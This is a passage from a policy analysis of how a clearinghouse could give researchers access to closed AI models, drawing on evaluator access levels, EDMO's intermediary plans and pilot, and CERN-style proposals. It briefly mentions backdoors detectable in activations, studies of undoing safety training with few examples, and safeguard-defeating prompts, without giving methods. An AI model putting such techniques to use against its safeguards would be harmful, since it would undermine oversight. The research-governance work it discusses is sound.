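In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues combined much of this earlier work into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They designed the levels for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities, and matched them to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. Each level specifies what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with significantly greater capabilities, and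 AL3 a major advance where the decision to release depends on the results.

A clearinghouse could adapt the levels for research. The last column below gives a study that would fit each one.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Possible study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers; written reasoning; versions from different stages of training or without safety training; filters on or off | System prompt; broad topics in the training data; safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Compare refusals across languages, with and without filters |
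| AL2 | AL1 plus token probabilities, sampling control, fine-tuning on the researcher's data and filter responses | AL1 plus tool settings and the methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Find how few examples undo safety training |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective and full access to filters | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Look for the user's politics in the model's activations |

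Even AL1 goes well beyond a commercial API, which does not let customers switch off the filters or use a model without safety training. Charnock and colleagues think companies can clearly provide AL2, because they consider it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to handle most of the remaining risks. Developers have provided fine-tuning, token probabilities and some control over sampling in the past. AL3 was still largely untried as of January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tested white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits came from open models.

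More of one kind of access does not always make up for less of another. An evaluator with every document about a model may still miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that would be easier to find in the model's activations. A large file of internal reports is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week to read it and run the tests.

The levels fit academic research less well than they fit evaluations before release. The political scientist studying sycophancy needs activations, which come only with AL3. That level would also give her a version without safety training and the means to retrain the model with her own objective, though she needs neither. The version without safety training already comes with AL1, although it could be more dangerous in the wrong hands than the activations she wants. If a clearinghouse granted whole levels, it would often break Bucknall and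 Trager's rule of giving researchers the least access their work requires.

Twenty business days may be enough to test a model before release, but many academic projects take months, and other teams may want to repeat them years later. The access levels do not require a developer to keep an old version available. Charnock and colleagues describe their wider list of access methods as a menu, and a clearinghouse could choose functions from it for each project and negotiate separately how long the model would remain available.

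## The European Digital Media Observatory's plan for an independent intermediary, 2021–2023

A permanent organisation would have steady work choosing functions for each project and negotiating how long a model stays available. Between 2021 and 2023 the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, media literacy experts and academics, planned such an organisation for data from digital platforms.

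Platforms had repeatedly cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as a reason not to share data with researchers. Article 40 of the GDPR allows organisations to write a code of conduct that explains how the law applies to their work, and a data protection authority can then approve the code. To address the platforms' objection, EDMO set up a working group in May 2021 to draft a code for platforms and researchers. Rebekah Tromble of George Washington University chaired the group, and its twelve members included employees of Meta, Google and Twitter. EDMO published the draft a year later in its *Report of the European Digital Media Observatory’s Working Group* (2022).

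### Platforms as reviewers of their critics

The GDPR puts most of the responsibility for personal data on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. When a platform gives data to a university, the platform is normally the controller for preparing and sharing it, and the university is the controller for the study. But if the platform helps to choose the research questions or methods, the two may become joint controllers of the study, and each can then be liable for all the damage the study causes.

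If the university leaked the data and a court awarded the affected users €1 million, they could collect the full sum from the platform even if the university was 90 per cent at fault. The platform would then have to recover €900,000 from the university. It could avoid paying only by proving that it bore no responsibility for the leak.

A platform therefore had good reason to stay out of the research, but before releasing any data it had to confirm that the project was genuine research and that the researchers would protect the data.

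The draft code was meant to keep this check small. A platform would publish a codebook listing and explaining the variables in a dataset. The researcher would write a plan setting out which data the project needed, what risks it posed to users and how to limit them. A data protection officer would approve the plan, and other reviewers would certify its ethics and methods. The platform would then read the plan, look at the certificates and sign a contract.

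This still made the company the last to review a proposal to study it. The working group also worried that smaller universities could not easily provide all these reviews. It recommended an independent intermediary body that would vet researchers for the platforms and check the platforms' codebooks on behalf of researchers. Only a majority of members approved publishing the report, but every member supported its proposed next steps. EDMO later described the call for a new body as unanimous.

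Meta and Twitter endorsed the idea in letters attached to the report. Meta wrote that without an independent reviewer, it would have to check researchers' safeguards itself, which would conflict with the researchers' interest in staying independent. It also did not want platforms to judge the scientific merit of proposals. Both companies stood to benefit, since the intermediary would take over a task that exposed them to lawsuits.

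AI developers face the same conflict over independence but less of the legal problem, unless a researcher wants to read users' conversations with a chatbot. They may therefore be less eager than Meta was to let someone else do the vetting.

Researchers often can't say exactly what they need until they have looked around, so the draft code let them apply twice, first for an exploratory phase and then for the main study. The second review would concentrate on what had changed. This arrangement would suit research on models well. The political scientist studying sycophancy, for example, could first find out which layers of the model carry information about a user's politics, then request the access she needed to test them properly.

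The working group was less keen on having researchers submit code to run on data they could not see, an approach the HathiTrust Research Center in the United States uses for copyrighted texts. It thought researchers could not feasibly explore the data or debug their code this way. OpenMined's mock data helps with debugging but does little to help researchers explore data when they do not yet know what to look for.

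### Six functions, for datasets and for models

In May 2023 a second working group, also chaired by Tromble, began to design the intermediary. The group's sixteen members included employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Several platforms had already promised, in an EU code of practice on disinformation, to help develop and fund a third party that could vet researchers.

The group set out six core functions for the intermediary in EDMO's *Core Tasks and Principles for an Independent Intermediary Body*, published in November 2023. The paper names generative AI companies, along with social media platforms and search engines, among the businesses whose data researchers need. It does not discuss access to the models themselves, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was represented in the group, so the functions need some adapting to cover model access.

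The body's first job would be to vet researchers and their plans. It would set common standards, review each applicant's qualifications, methods, ethics and data protection, and certify the result to platforms and regulators. It could also accredit universities to do these reviews themselves. The standards would be modular, so the body could cover a regime with an extra requirement, such as publishing the results, just by adding a question to the review.

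For access to a model, a security plan would replace the data protection plan. According to Tromble and de Vreese's *Report on the EDMO DSA Data Access Pilot* (2024), the draft code graded risk by what users would reasonably expect and how a study might affect their rights. A code for models would instead grade risk by what someone could do with stolen or misused access. The review of methods could stay much the same. Under the draft code, reviewers would ask whether a technique suited the research question, but not whether the researcher was using its latest version. Reviewers of model access could likewise confirm that the political scientist needs activations and leave the choice of classifier to her.

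The rules on who may apply would need more work before they could be used for AI. The draft code covered nonprofit research organisations with a state-recognised public-interest mission and excluded any that upheld national security. These rules would shut out commercial auditors and perhaps the UK's AI Security Institute.

The second function, reviewing codebooks and data, addresses the kind of failure that spoiled Facebook's dataset, which had left out about half of its American users. The body would check that a codebook explained where the data came from and what biases they might contain. It could also audit the "data pipeline", the steps by which a company extracts and processes the data, to see whether anything was missing. Individual researchers cannot do this. Ginsborg (2024), in *Report on EDMO Workshop on Platform Data Access for Researchers*, also concluded that an independent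 organisation should test the data, because researchers had doubts about what they were getting.

The equivalent of a codebook for a model would give its exact version, an outline of its training, and the filters and hidden instructions around it. An audit would check that researchers had the same model as the public. The body could send several thousand identical prompts to the research interface and the public product and compare how often each refused. A large difference would need explaining, but similar refusal rates would not prove that the models were the same. Inspectors with access to the developer's servers could determine whether they were by comparing the weight files.

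EDMO also wanted the body to convene researchers regularly to tell platforms and regulators which data to provide first. This would give researchers more say than Liang and colleagues' review board, where developers named the priorities. Researchers studying AI models might have to choose between access to activations and keeping an old version online for another year, since both take the developer's money and staff time.

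The fourth function is mediation. A researcher who lost access could appeal to the body, and a platform that suspected a researcher of breaking its rules could ask for an independent review. Disputes would probably be common with AI models, because a researcher testing safeguards sends the same kinds of prompts as an attacker. The mediator could compare the researcher's account activity with the approved research plan and might settle the question within a day. EDMO meant mediation to resolve disagreements before anyone turned to government enforcement. It would not be binding, so a developer could still refuse to reopen the account.

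The body would also own the code of conduct and ensure that platforms and researchers followed it. The GDPR requires a code to have an owner, usually an industry association, and a body that monitors compliance. No association represented both platforms and researchers, so the draft code could not take effect until somebody created one. A clearinghouse for models would need a different code, with rules on such matters as how long developers keep old versions available and how researchers report dangerous flaws. Its monitors would have to watch developers as well as researchers, for example by recording how often the research interface was down.

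Finally, the body would advise regulators, mainly the Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities that handle researchers' requests under the EU's Digital Services Act. It could assess an application and give an opinion, but the regulator would decide. A similar body for AI models could advise a regulator in this way only if the regulator had the power to order access. Otherwise, it would in effect be advising the developer, much like the board that Liang and colleagues proposed.

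### Independence, money and the missing final report

The 2023 paper says that the body's governance must keep powerful outside institutions from unduly influencing it, and that neither its funders nor its clients may control it. Trustees would represent the general public, not a region or interest group. The body would publish its main financial documents and record the reasons for its decisions. Its bylaws would provide for independent review of trustees, board members and staff, with sanctions where needed.

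These safeguards matter because the plan gives one organisation the power to write the standards, apply them, monitor compliance and mediate disputes. A researcher it had turned down could hardly see it as a neutral mediator. EDMO would have allowed the organisation to appoint outside monitors for the code, and a clearinghouse could likewise appoint outsiders to handle appeals.

The funding principle is harder to put into practice. If four companies each paid a quarter of the budget, any of them could cut it by 25 per cent by leaving. Fixed contributions for several years would weaken that threat, as would a compulsory levy. Foundations can also withdraw, as those behind Social Science One did when Facebook failed to deliver its data. The paper commits the body to being financially sustainable but does not specify who would pay.

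When EDMO launched the working group, it gave the group six months to work out the proposed intermediary's structure, staffing, budget, legal form and location, and a timetable for its first phases. In November 2023 the group said it would set out the structure within weeks, and that a final public report would include recommendations on governance and financing.

That report does not appear to have been published. In September 2024 Ginsborg wrote that EDMO had yet to establish the body, and three months later Tromble and de Vreese wrote that EDMO was planning it. They disclosed that its budget included payment for expert reviewers, but the most practical parts of the plan, including how many people the body would employ and what it would cost, seem never to have been made public.

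The draft code stalled as well. In 2022 EDMO expected data protection authorities to approve it after a few more weeks of consultation, but it was still a draft in late 2024.

### Support and objections

In April and May 2023, while the second working group was starting, the European Commission asked for evidence on researchers' access to data. It received 133 contributions, according to its summary of the responses, *Digital Services Act* (2023). Respondents asked for a standard application procedure and clearer criteria for vetting researchers.

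Several respondents supported an intermediary. CITRIS Policy Lab (2023), at the University of California, Berkeley, expected platforms to be involved in some of the vetting, which would call researchers' independence into question. McNally (2023), in *Response to the Call for Evidence for Delegated Regulation on data access*, recommended an intermediary on behalf of a research centre at University College Dublin. Members of these academic groups stood to gain from easier access, so the groups' support does not show that the design would work.

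CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, made the body its main recommendation and wanted it to have legal personality and a yearly budget. An organisation with legal personality can sign contracts and go to court in its own name, which would help an AI clearinghouse if a developer did not provide what it had promised. Under CDT Europe's proposal, platforms could comment on an application, but only on practical matters such as whether the data existed and whether sharing them would harm privacy or security.

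CDT Europe also proposed a test of consistency. The body would help pick applications at random and send them to a regulator in another country, to see whether that regulator reached the same decision. A clearinghouse could copy this by giving every twentieth application to a second panel. If the panels often disagreed, that would show that the standards were too vague or the reviewers needed more training.

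Critics mostly questioned particular features of the plan. Twitter objected that the draft code's definition of a research organisation might admit advocacy groups that use research to sway public opinion. Tromble replied that the group had tried to be as inclusive as the GDPR allowed, and that the law's requirements on methods and institutions were still strict (Hendrix, 2022, *Working Group Publishes New Draft Code for Researcher Access to Platform Data*). Her answer would not fully apply to AI, because the GDPR does not impose those requirements on researchers who handle no personal data, so a clearinghouse would have to write its own requirements for them.

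Another concern was delay, since an application might have to pass through the intermediary, a regulator and a data protection authority. In *Implementing Data Access*, Darius and Stockmann (2023) called for fast procedures between the three. EDMO expected the intermediary to save regulators time by finding expert reviewers for them, and accredited universities could handle some applications themselves. Ginsborg reports that researchers EDMO surveyed went further and suggested approving whole organisations instead of individual projects. That would be quicker, but for access to AI models it would remove the check on whether each project needs risky functions such as fine-tuning.

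The more basic objection is that an intermediary may be unnecessary. An independent report published by the UK government, which was not about EDMO's plan, describes a model in which platforms accredit researchers and give them data directly while a regulator enforces the rules. This could cost less to run and give researchers timely access. But companies would again vet the people who study them, the problem that led EDMO to propose the intermediary. Smart Data Research UK (2026) reports that a later British taskforce preferred to have both, with an independent organisation to help manage accreditation and secure access, and the platforms' own interfaces kept for research that needs real-time data.

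## The European trial of an intermediary, 2023–2024

In October 2023, while its working group was still designing the intermediary, EDMO began a pilot in which one scholar acted as the intermediary. The pilot rehearsed a procedure under the Digital Services Act by which a regulator can send a large platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand to give specified data to an approved researcher. The Act was already in force, but the European Commission had not yet written the detailed rules, and EDMO hoped its findings would inform them. EDMO also wanted to test its draft code of conduct.

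CASD, the French secure data centre that hosted the data, had expected conclusions in the first quarter of 2024, but Tromble and de Vreese did not report them until that December. By then, the Commission had published draft rules and was asking for comments.

### Who took part, and on what terms

Meta and TikTok supplied the data, and researchers from Institut Mines-Télécom in France and the University of Amsterdam applied for it together. The French, Dutch and Irish regulators took part because researchers can submit an application to the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its European base makes the final decision. Meta and TikTok both have theirs in Ireland. The three countries' data protection authorities also joined, although the Act did not require their review.

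Many of the participants had a stake in the plan. Meta, TikTok, CASD and both research institutions had members in the working group that EDMO set up to design the intermediary. Tromble chaired the working group and the pilot, and de Vreese, who signed the final report with her, worked at the University of Amsterdam. People who had designed the intermediary were therefore judging its trial. They reported openly on what went wrong, but their praise for the intermediary deserves more caution than their complaints about contracts.

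The pilot departed from real conditions in several ways, mostly to get everyone to take part. The largest departure was that EDMO agreed the datasets with the companies in advance, and the researchers had to find questions that those datasets could answer. Normally a researcher would start with a question and ask for the data it required. EDMO did insist on records about individuals, since totals and averages would not have tested the privacy rules.

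Meta offered a new version of its data on shared web links. Social Science One had received this data only as totals with random noise added, but the new version would contain records of individual users, with random codes in place of their identities. Researchers could use these records to study which kinds of users saw and reacted to posts linking to particular sites, such as those known for disinformation.

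TikTok offered records of users' complaints about content and its response to each one. Researchers could use them to see, for example, whether TikTok handled complaints from younger and older users differently.

The researchers also knew far more than most applicants would. They received codebooks before they applied, though these took several rounds of questions to become usable. They also knew they would work in CASD's secure processing environment, a controlled system that researchers log in to remotely. Tromble and de Vreese thought this environment was probably stricter than necessary. The draft code would have rated the projects as medium risk and recommended a restricted API, which gives researchers more choice of methods. The participants used CASD anyway, to see whether a neutral host could replace secure systems run by the platforms themselves.

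EDMO paid the researchers a stipend, and their institutions had lawyers, data protection officers and technical staff to help them. The companies took part voluntarily, whereas the Act would compel them to respond.

### From application to data

The Amsterdam team led the application for TikTok's data and sent it to the Dutch regulator. Institut Mines-Télécom led the application for Meta's data and sent it to the French regulator. Each application contained proof that the researchers worked for a nonprofit research organisation, a declaration that they had no conflicts of interest, and a plan describing the study, its risks and the proposed safeguards.

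The regulators checked that the documents were complete, and one asked for a missing item. They then passed the applications to the scholar acting as the intermediary, who recruited experts to assess data protection, ethics and scientific merit. Meanwhile, the regulators and the data protection authorities did their own reviews. The scholar sent favourable opinions to the French and Dutch regulators, who approved the applications and forwarded them to Ireland.

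The Irish regulator also reviewed the applications and was then supposed to issue mock reasoned requests to the companies, but never did. Tromble and de Vreese blame a combination of problems, including overstretched data protection authorities, staff changes at the Irish regulator, practical difficulties between the Amsterdam researchers and CASD, and a dispute over TikTok's contract.

The researchers still received Meta's data. Meta had arranged for CASD to open access once the mock intermediary confirmed in a letter that the outside reviews were positive. In one of the two cases, therefore, a neutral host provided access to a company's data once independent reviewers had approved, without an order from a regulator. This part of the pilot most resembles a voluntary clearinghouse for AI models, although Meta had chosen the dataset and set the conditions.

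### Too few reviewers, and too little time

The mock intermediary invited 15 experts from around the world, and fewer than half were available. That was enough for two applications, but a permanent body seeking three reviews for each of 100 applications would have to send more than 600 invitations if experts accepted at the same rate.

The experts who took part submitted their reviews on time, but several struggled with the task despite detailed written guidance. Some expected the long methods sections of a scientific proposal, while the application focused on why the researchers needed the data and how they would protect it. The scholar could answer questions and correct misunderstandings individually, which would be impossible with hundreds of reviewers. Tromble and de Vreese concluded that an intermediary would need proper training materials.

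One regulator gave the experts' opinions considerable weight, while another did a more thorough review of its own. The data protection authorities looked for the standard assessment forms they knew, and nobody had time to reconcile those forms with EDMO's templates.

The Commission's draft rules would have given the regulator in the platform's country 21 days to decide on a complete application. Tromble and de Vreese considered this unrealistic even under the best conditions and recommended 60 days.

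Another problem was that researchers had to assess risks before they knew what data they would get. The participants called this the "chicken and egg dilemma". Suppose a researcher asks for users' exact birth years, as estimated by the platform's software, and proposes strict safeguards because such detail makes people easier to identify. If the platform then replies that it has only broad age bands, the safeguards may be excessive, but the regulator has already approved them. In the pilot, even with codebooks, the researchers did not know how many people the data covered or what the companies' contracts would require. Tromble and de Vreese therefore wanted regulators to approve researchers on the best information available and let them revise their risk assessments later.

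A researcher who wants to study a closed model would face much the same difficulty. The political scientist from the earlier example cannot say how securely she needs to handle activations until the developer tells her which layers she will see and whether she can download them.

### Two contracts

The companies took different approaches to contracts, as the table shows.

| | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
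| Data | Views of and reactions to posts with web links | Users' complaints about content and the outcomes |
| Lead team | Institut Mines-Télécom | University of Amsterdam |
| First regulator | French | Dutch |
| Agreement with researchers | None; they signed CASD's standard terms | Direct agreement required |
| Time allowed | 90 days | 365 days |
| Result | Researchers used the data | Researchers never reached the data |

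Meta signed a contract only with CASD. The researchers' institutions signed CASD's standard agreements, some of which they had already signed for other work. The researchers preferred this to negotiating with a company much more powerful than their universities.

Meta repeatedly refused to show anyone else its contract with CASD. The researchers learned roughly what would trigger their access, but could not find out whether other terms limited the analyses they could run or their right to download the results. Tromble and de Vreese wanted regulators to make platforms disclose any terms that might affect the research.

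TikTok also deposited its data with CASD, but it wanted an agreement with the researchers too. It started from EDMO's *Data Sharing Agreement* (2022), a model contract between a platform and researchers or, more often, their institutions. The two sides exchanged many drafts but got stuck on three points, which the model contract helps to explain.

The first issue was who was responsible for security. Under the model, both sides must regularly check that the security measures still work, but whoever receives the data must protect it, and the platform shares that duty only during transmission. This is reasonable if a university keeps a copy on its own server. In the pilot, however, CASD held the data and the researchers only logged in. The model counts anyone who "accesses" data as a recipient, so a literal reading would have made the researchers responsible for servers they did not run. TikTok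 and the researchers had to decide how to divide the duties between the researchers and CASD.

They also disagreed about each party's duties after a data breach. The model requires the recipient to limit the damage and, if users are at risk, to notify the platform and the data protection authority. If the risk is high, the recipient must normally tell the users as well. If someone had broken into CASD's system, the researchers might have learned of it after everyone else. They could not have contacted the users without TikTok's help, because they would have had only random codes.

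The remaining dispute was about personal data that researchers might infer. EU law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, such as health, religion and political opinions. TikTok's dataset contained none, but researchers could infer some from it. For instance, if a user had complained about dozens of videos supporting the same party, a researcher might guess how that person votes. The parties could not easily agree what duties, if any, the researchers would then have. Under the model contract, researchers specify in advance their legal grounds for handling such data, which is difficult if they have not planned the inference.

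At least one researcher was not comfortable signing, so the whole group went without TikTok's data. Tromble and de Vreese do not say which clause was decisive.

Meta's structure reduces the number of contracts needed when a clearinghouse serves many institutions. If five developers each signed with 100 universities, they would have to negotiate 500 contracts. If each developer and university signed only with the clearinghouse, there would be 105. But the universities would depend on the clearinghouse to refuse bad terms, and they could not judge whether it had done so if the developers' contracts stayed secret.

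### Ninety days with Meta's data

Meta at first offered only 30 days of access, citing its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which Facebook had also invoked against Social Science One. EDMO's negotiators knew that the Commission had publicly warned the company against using the settlement to obstruct research in the public interest. Under pressure, Meta acknowledged that the settlement did not require a 30-day limit and extended access to 90 days.

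Even this was not enough time for the researchers to finish the limited analyses they had planned. The EU's standard of 20 business days for most AI evaluations is slightly shorter than Meta's opening offer. The comparison is rough, because evaluators who arrive with tests ready to run can work faster than academics exploring an unfamiliar dataset. Still, it suggests that a clearinghouse should not apply the evaluators' timetable to academic projects.

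The researchers had intended to focus on whether the data were complete and accurate. The few checks they managed suggested that some of Meta's data were missing, but the researchers lost access before they could confirm this. None of the participants had planned what to do if the data were faulty, despite the errors in Facebook's earlier dataset.

Tromble and de Vreese describe both companies as eager partners and do not suggest that either acted in bad faith. Many employees who prepared the data did not understand how researchers would use it, so they could not tell when a routine engineering decision might spoil a study. EDMO recommended letting researchers request mediation themselves, including after they had received the data. The draft rules did not give them that right.

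### What two datasets can show about access to models

Two attempts, one of which led to a delivery, are too few to estimate how often an intermediary would succeed. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). Both companies also volunteered, which makes them a poor guide to companies that did not.

The comparison of the contracts is also weaker than it looks, because the applications had different lead teams, regulators and datasets. The Amsterdam researchers had separate difficulties with CASD, so they might have failed to reach TikTok's data even under Meta's arrangement. The researchers' own reasons for preferring that arrangement are a better argument for it.

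Tromble and de Vreese conclude that an intermediary can significantly streamline vetting. The pilot shows that a scholar with good contacts can get two applications reviewed promptly, but it did not compare this with regulators finding experts themselves. Everyone who decided on the applications approved them, so the pilot did not test whether the intermediary would catch a bad proposal or what would happen if a regulator disagreed with the intermediary. No company received a formal demand during the pilot, so it provides no evidence about how companies respond to one.

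The failures are more informative, because a single case can expose a problem planners overlooked. EDMO put most of its effort into vetting, which went fairly well. The worst problems came afterwards, with contracts, deadlines and data quality. I see no reason to expect these to be easier with AI models.

Access to frontier models would probably be harder to arrange in some ways. Meta could deposit a dataset with CASD and do little more, but few developers of closed models would hand their weights to an outside host. They would therefore have to keep the model and its research interface running for the whole project, and could delay a study by assigning too few engineers to it. Reviewers would also have to judge the risk of theft and misuse, for which there is less established guidance than for privacy.

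The dispute over special categories would mostly disappear unless researchers wanted to read users' conversations, but a similar one could easily replace it. A researcher studying flattery might accidentally find a way to make the model give dangerous instructions, and a contract would have to specify whom she must tell and whether she could continue her work.

### The body that EDMO never founded

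When the pilot's report came out in December 2024, EDMO still intended to create a permanent intermediary, but within six weeks the companies had withdrawn their promise to pay for one.

They had made that promise in Commitment 27 of the EU's code of practice on disinformation. In January 2025 the companies submitted new lists of the commitments they were willing to keep. The Commission was about to turn the voluntary code into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, which would subject their promises to annual independent audits. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had all dropped Commitment 27. Their withdrawal from the intermediary was part of a broader reduction in which they cut the number of measures they supported by 31 per cent.

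TikTok (2025) wrote that the commitment might overlap with the Commission's forthcoming rules, and that it required a joint industry commitment that was "non-existent at the moment". It also cited its part in the pilot as proof of its good intentions. Meta (2025) described the commitment as contingent on EDMO's progress and on the same rules. Meta was therefore waiting for EDMO, TikTok for the rest of the industry, and EDMO presumably for money from both, so any company could leave without appearing to have ended the project.

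The final rules, adopted in July 2025, left vetting to the national regulators rather than to an intermediary. The regulators may consult outside experts and have 80 working days to deal with an application (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025). That paper, *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, calls for well-funded, independent "intermediaries", but uses the word to mean the regulators. De Vreese, who had helped plan the intermediary, co-wrote both this paper and *Time To Deliver* (2025). The latter sets out tasks for regulators, researchers and platforms under the new rules but none for a separate body, so he had apparently stopped counting on the intermediary.

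EDMO never founded the body. In August 2026, its *Access To Data* page still described creating the body as future work. A month later Katrin Weller, who had belonged to the working group, gave a talk on access to platform data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search* (Bruns, 2026) reports that she described the regulators as major gatekeepers who had not yet approved any application for non-public data.

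The platforms' reluctance did less damage than it might have because the Digital Services Act gave regulators the power to do much of the intermediary's work. If the sponsors of a voluntary scheme for access to closed AI models left, researchers would have no such fallback. A clearinghouse would be more secure if each developer agreed to pay its share whether or not the others joined.

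## International facilities on the model of CERN, and a treaty to found them, from 2023

The platforms could easily abandon EDMO's intermediary because their promise to fund it was voluntary. Governments can make a shared institution harder to abandon by founding it with a treaty. The usual example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve European countries founded in 1954. Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have proposed international AI facilities based on CERN. Most would build their own AI models, but one, the AI Safety Project, would get them from developers, as a clearinghouse would.

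### What CERN's members agreed to

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the member states pay for the laboratory roughly in proportion to their national incomes, although the council can set a cap or make allowances for a poor country. A member that falls about two years behind with its payments normally loses its vote. No country could leave in the first seven years, and a member that wants to leave has to stay until the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice.

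The laboratory has legal personality in every member state. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and governments may not try to influence them. It does no work for military requirements, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. If members disagree about what the convention means and the council cannot settle the dispute, it normally goes to the International Court of Justice.

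Hoos and Irgens lead Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories that wants a centre like CERN for AI. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, they credit CERN's founding treaty with much of its success. They also stress that CERN brings people and equipment together in one place, that visiting scientists take what they learn back to their own countries, and that public money alone funds it, which protects its decisions from private interests.

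The convention does, however, let a director accept gifts whose conditions do not conflict with CERN's purposes. A clearinghouse would need such a rule, because developers would probably donate much of what it distributed. Anthropic's 2024 contribution to the NAIRR pilot excluded evaluations of Claude. A body set up to study closed models independently would have had to refuse that condition, or at least not count the gift as access.

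### A machine that somebody else owns

CERN's rules on contributions, staff and legal personality would suit an access body with few changes. But CERN built its own accelerators with its members' money, so no outside company could decide who used them, switch them off or quietly replace them. Because companies own the most capable closed models, an international access body could have a secure budget and independent staff and still have nothing to offer researchers. Social Science One was in much the same position while it waited for Facebook's data.

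A laboratory can use an accelerator for decades, but frontier models become outdated so quickly that a body brokering access to them would need new ones every few months. CERN's council approves major new programmes by a two-thirds majority of all members. If an access body's member states had to vote on each model, researchers might not get it until after the developer had withdrawn it from sale. To avoid that delay, the treaty would have to cover future models automatically.

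CERN's commitment to publish would also need adapting, because a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might help a criminal, whereas a measurement of a particle's mass is unlikely to. An access body could withhold the details of such prompts for a time, as Longpre and colleagues recommend. CERN's ban on military work is harder to adapt. It would stop defence ministries from using the body to find better weapons, as many researchers would want. But it might also stop a ministry from studying whether a model helps people make biological weapons, even though a university could do the same study.

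A clause in CERN's treaty requires members to share relevant scientific and technical information, except where a member considers that doing so would harm its security. The exception did little harm at CERN because the laboratory owned its equipment. If an access treaty copied the clause unchanged, a government could use the exception to withhold every model its companies made, which would defeat the treaty's purpose.

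### The AI Safety Project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes four kinds of international body, including an AI Safety Project. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would have had to supply some of the models.

The Project would follow the model of CERN and ITER, an international fusion energy project. It would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models through agreements with leading developers. It would recruit experts in AI and other fields to work together to make advanced systems more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues point out that safety research is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Companies and governments acting alone may therefore spend too little on it, and the Project would let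 them pool their contributions.

Unlike CERN, the Project would not have to be an organisation of governments. Ho and colleagues expected the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, because views of the risk varied widely around the world. They wanted broad membership in the long run, so that other countries would trust the research and use it. The Project would publish findings relevant to safety. Its members could own other commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which might give more states a reason to join.

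Unlike a clearinghouse, which would let researchers elsewhere pursue their own topics, the Project would hire researchers and choose topics for them. The political scientist who wants to study sycophancy could use a clearinghouse without leaving her university, but to use the Project she would probably have to join it or persuade its staff to take up her question. Both would have to persuade developers to share their models, and would then have to keep those models secure.

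Ho and colleagues raise two objections to their own design. One is that the Project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier systems. Researchers may understand a system better when they work beside the people making it, and a company that loses its safety staff may build less carefully. Ho and colleagues suggest giving company researchers joint appointments or advisory roles at the Project. They also think the problem may shrink if companies come to treat safety as a routine practice, separate from research.

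Joint appointments would keep expertise in the companies, but they would weaken the Project's independence. A researcher whose main salary came from a developer might hesitate to publish a damaging result about its model. CERN's rule against outside instructions would forbid the developer to interfere, but it could do little about the researcher's own caution. The whole objection matters less for a clearinghouse, which would need some reviewers and engineers but could leave most researchers in their existing jobs.

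The other objection is that access could lead to theft and the spread of dangerous technology. Someone with access could copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or learn enough about its design to build something similar. In March 2023, Stanford researchers had trained a small model called Alpaca on the output of an OpenAI model, showing that imitation could be cheap. Ho and colleagues accept that adequate access may be hard to negotiate because these secrets are so valuable to developers.

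In reply, they propose to restrict membership, divide up information so that few people see all of it, and structure the access and review work internally. They also argue that different research needs different access. Researchers can develop tests for dangerous abilities through an API. Research into a model's inner workings requires its weights and architecture, but may not need the newest model, which developers most want to protect.

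By this last argument, a clearinghouse could offer API access to the latest model and deeper access to the one before, though reassuring findings about the older model may not apply to the newer one. Restricting membership also conflicts with the broad membership that Ho and colleagues want in the long run. They may have meant the Project to start small and expand as its security improved, but they do not say when a country that developers distrust could join.

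The reply does not really explain why a developer would agree to give access. Better security makes giving access less risky, but it does not give the company a reason to do so. Partly because of this problem, Ho and colleagues leave open whether the Project would be the best way to pursue safety research.

### Designs that build or buy their own models

The same paper describes a second body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which could acquire models from companies or develop its own. Its main aim would be to bring the benefits of AI to countries that lack the money or skills to build it. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, an international partnership that negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines on behalf of poor countries. A clearinghouse could similarly bargain with developers on behalf of hundreds of universities, and would probably get better terms than most could get alone.

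The Collaborative might offer safe technology to states that agreed to regulate AI more strictly. This would give states a reason to join but also spread powerful general-purpose systems. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that accept common rules. They also note that access alone may not help a country that lacks trained people or infrastructure.

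Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everybody else. The consortium would not need to ask companies for access, since they would have no comparable models. But it would be exclusive and highly secure, so independent researchers might find its models as hard to study as any company's, and they would have no other developer of comparable models to approach. The proposal does not address whether countries would agree to the moratorium.

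The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European institution of this kind. In 2024, Pataki, Reddel and colleagues called on the EU to pool its resources and develop world-class, trustworthy AI models. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) sets out a blueprint for the institution, which the Centre says would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and encourage innovation in Europe. Pataki and Reddel put the cost at €30–35 billion.

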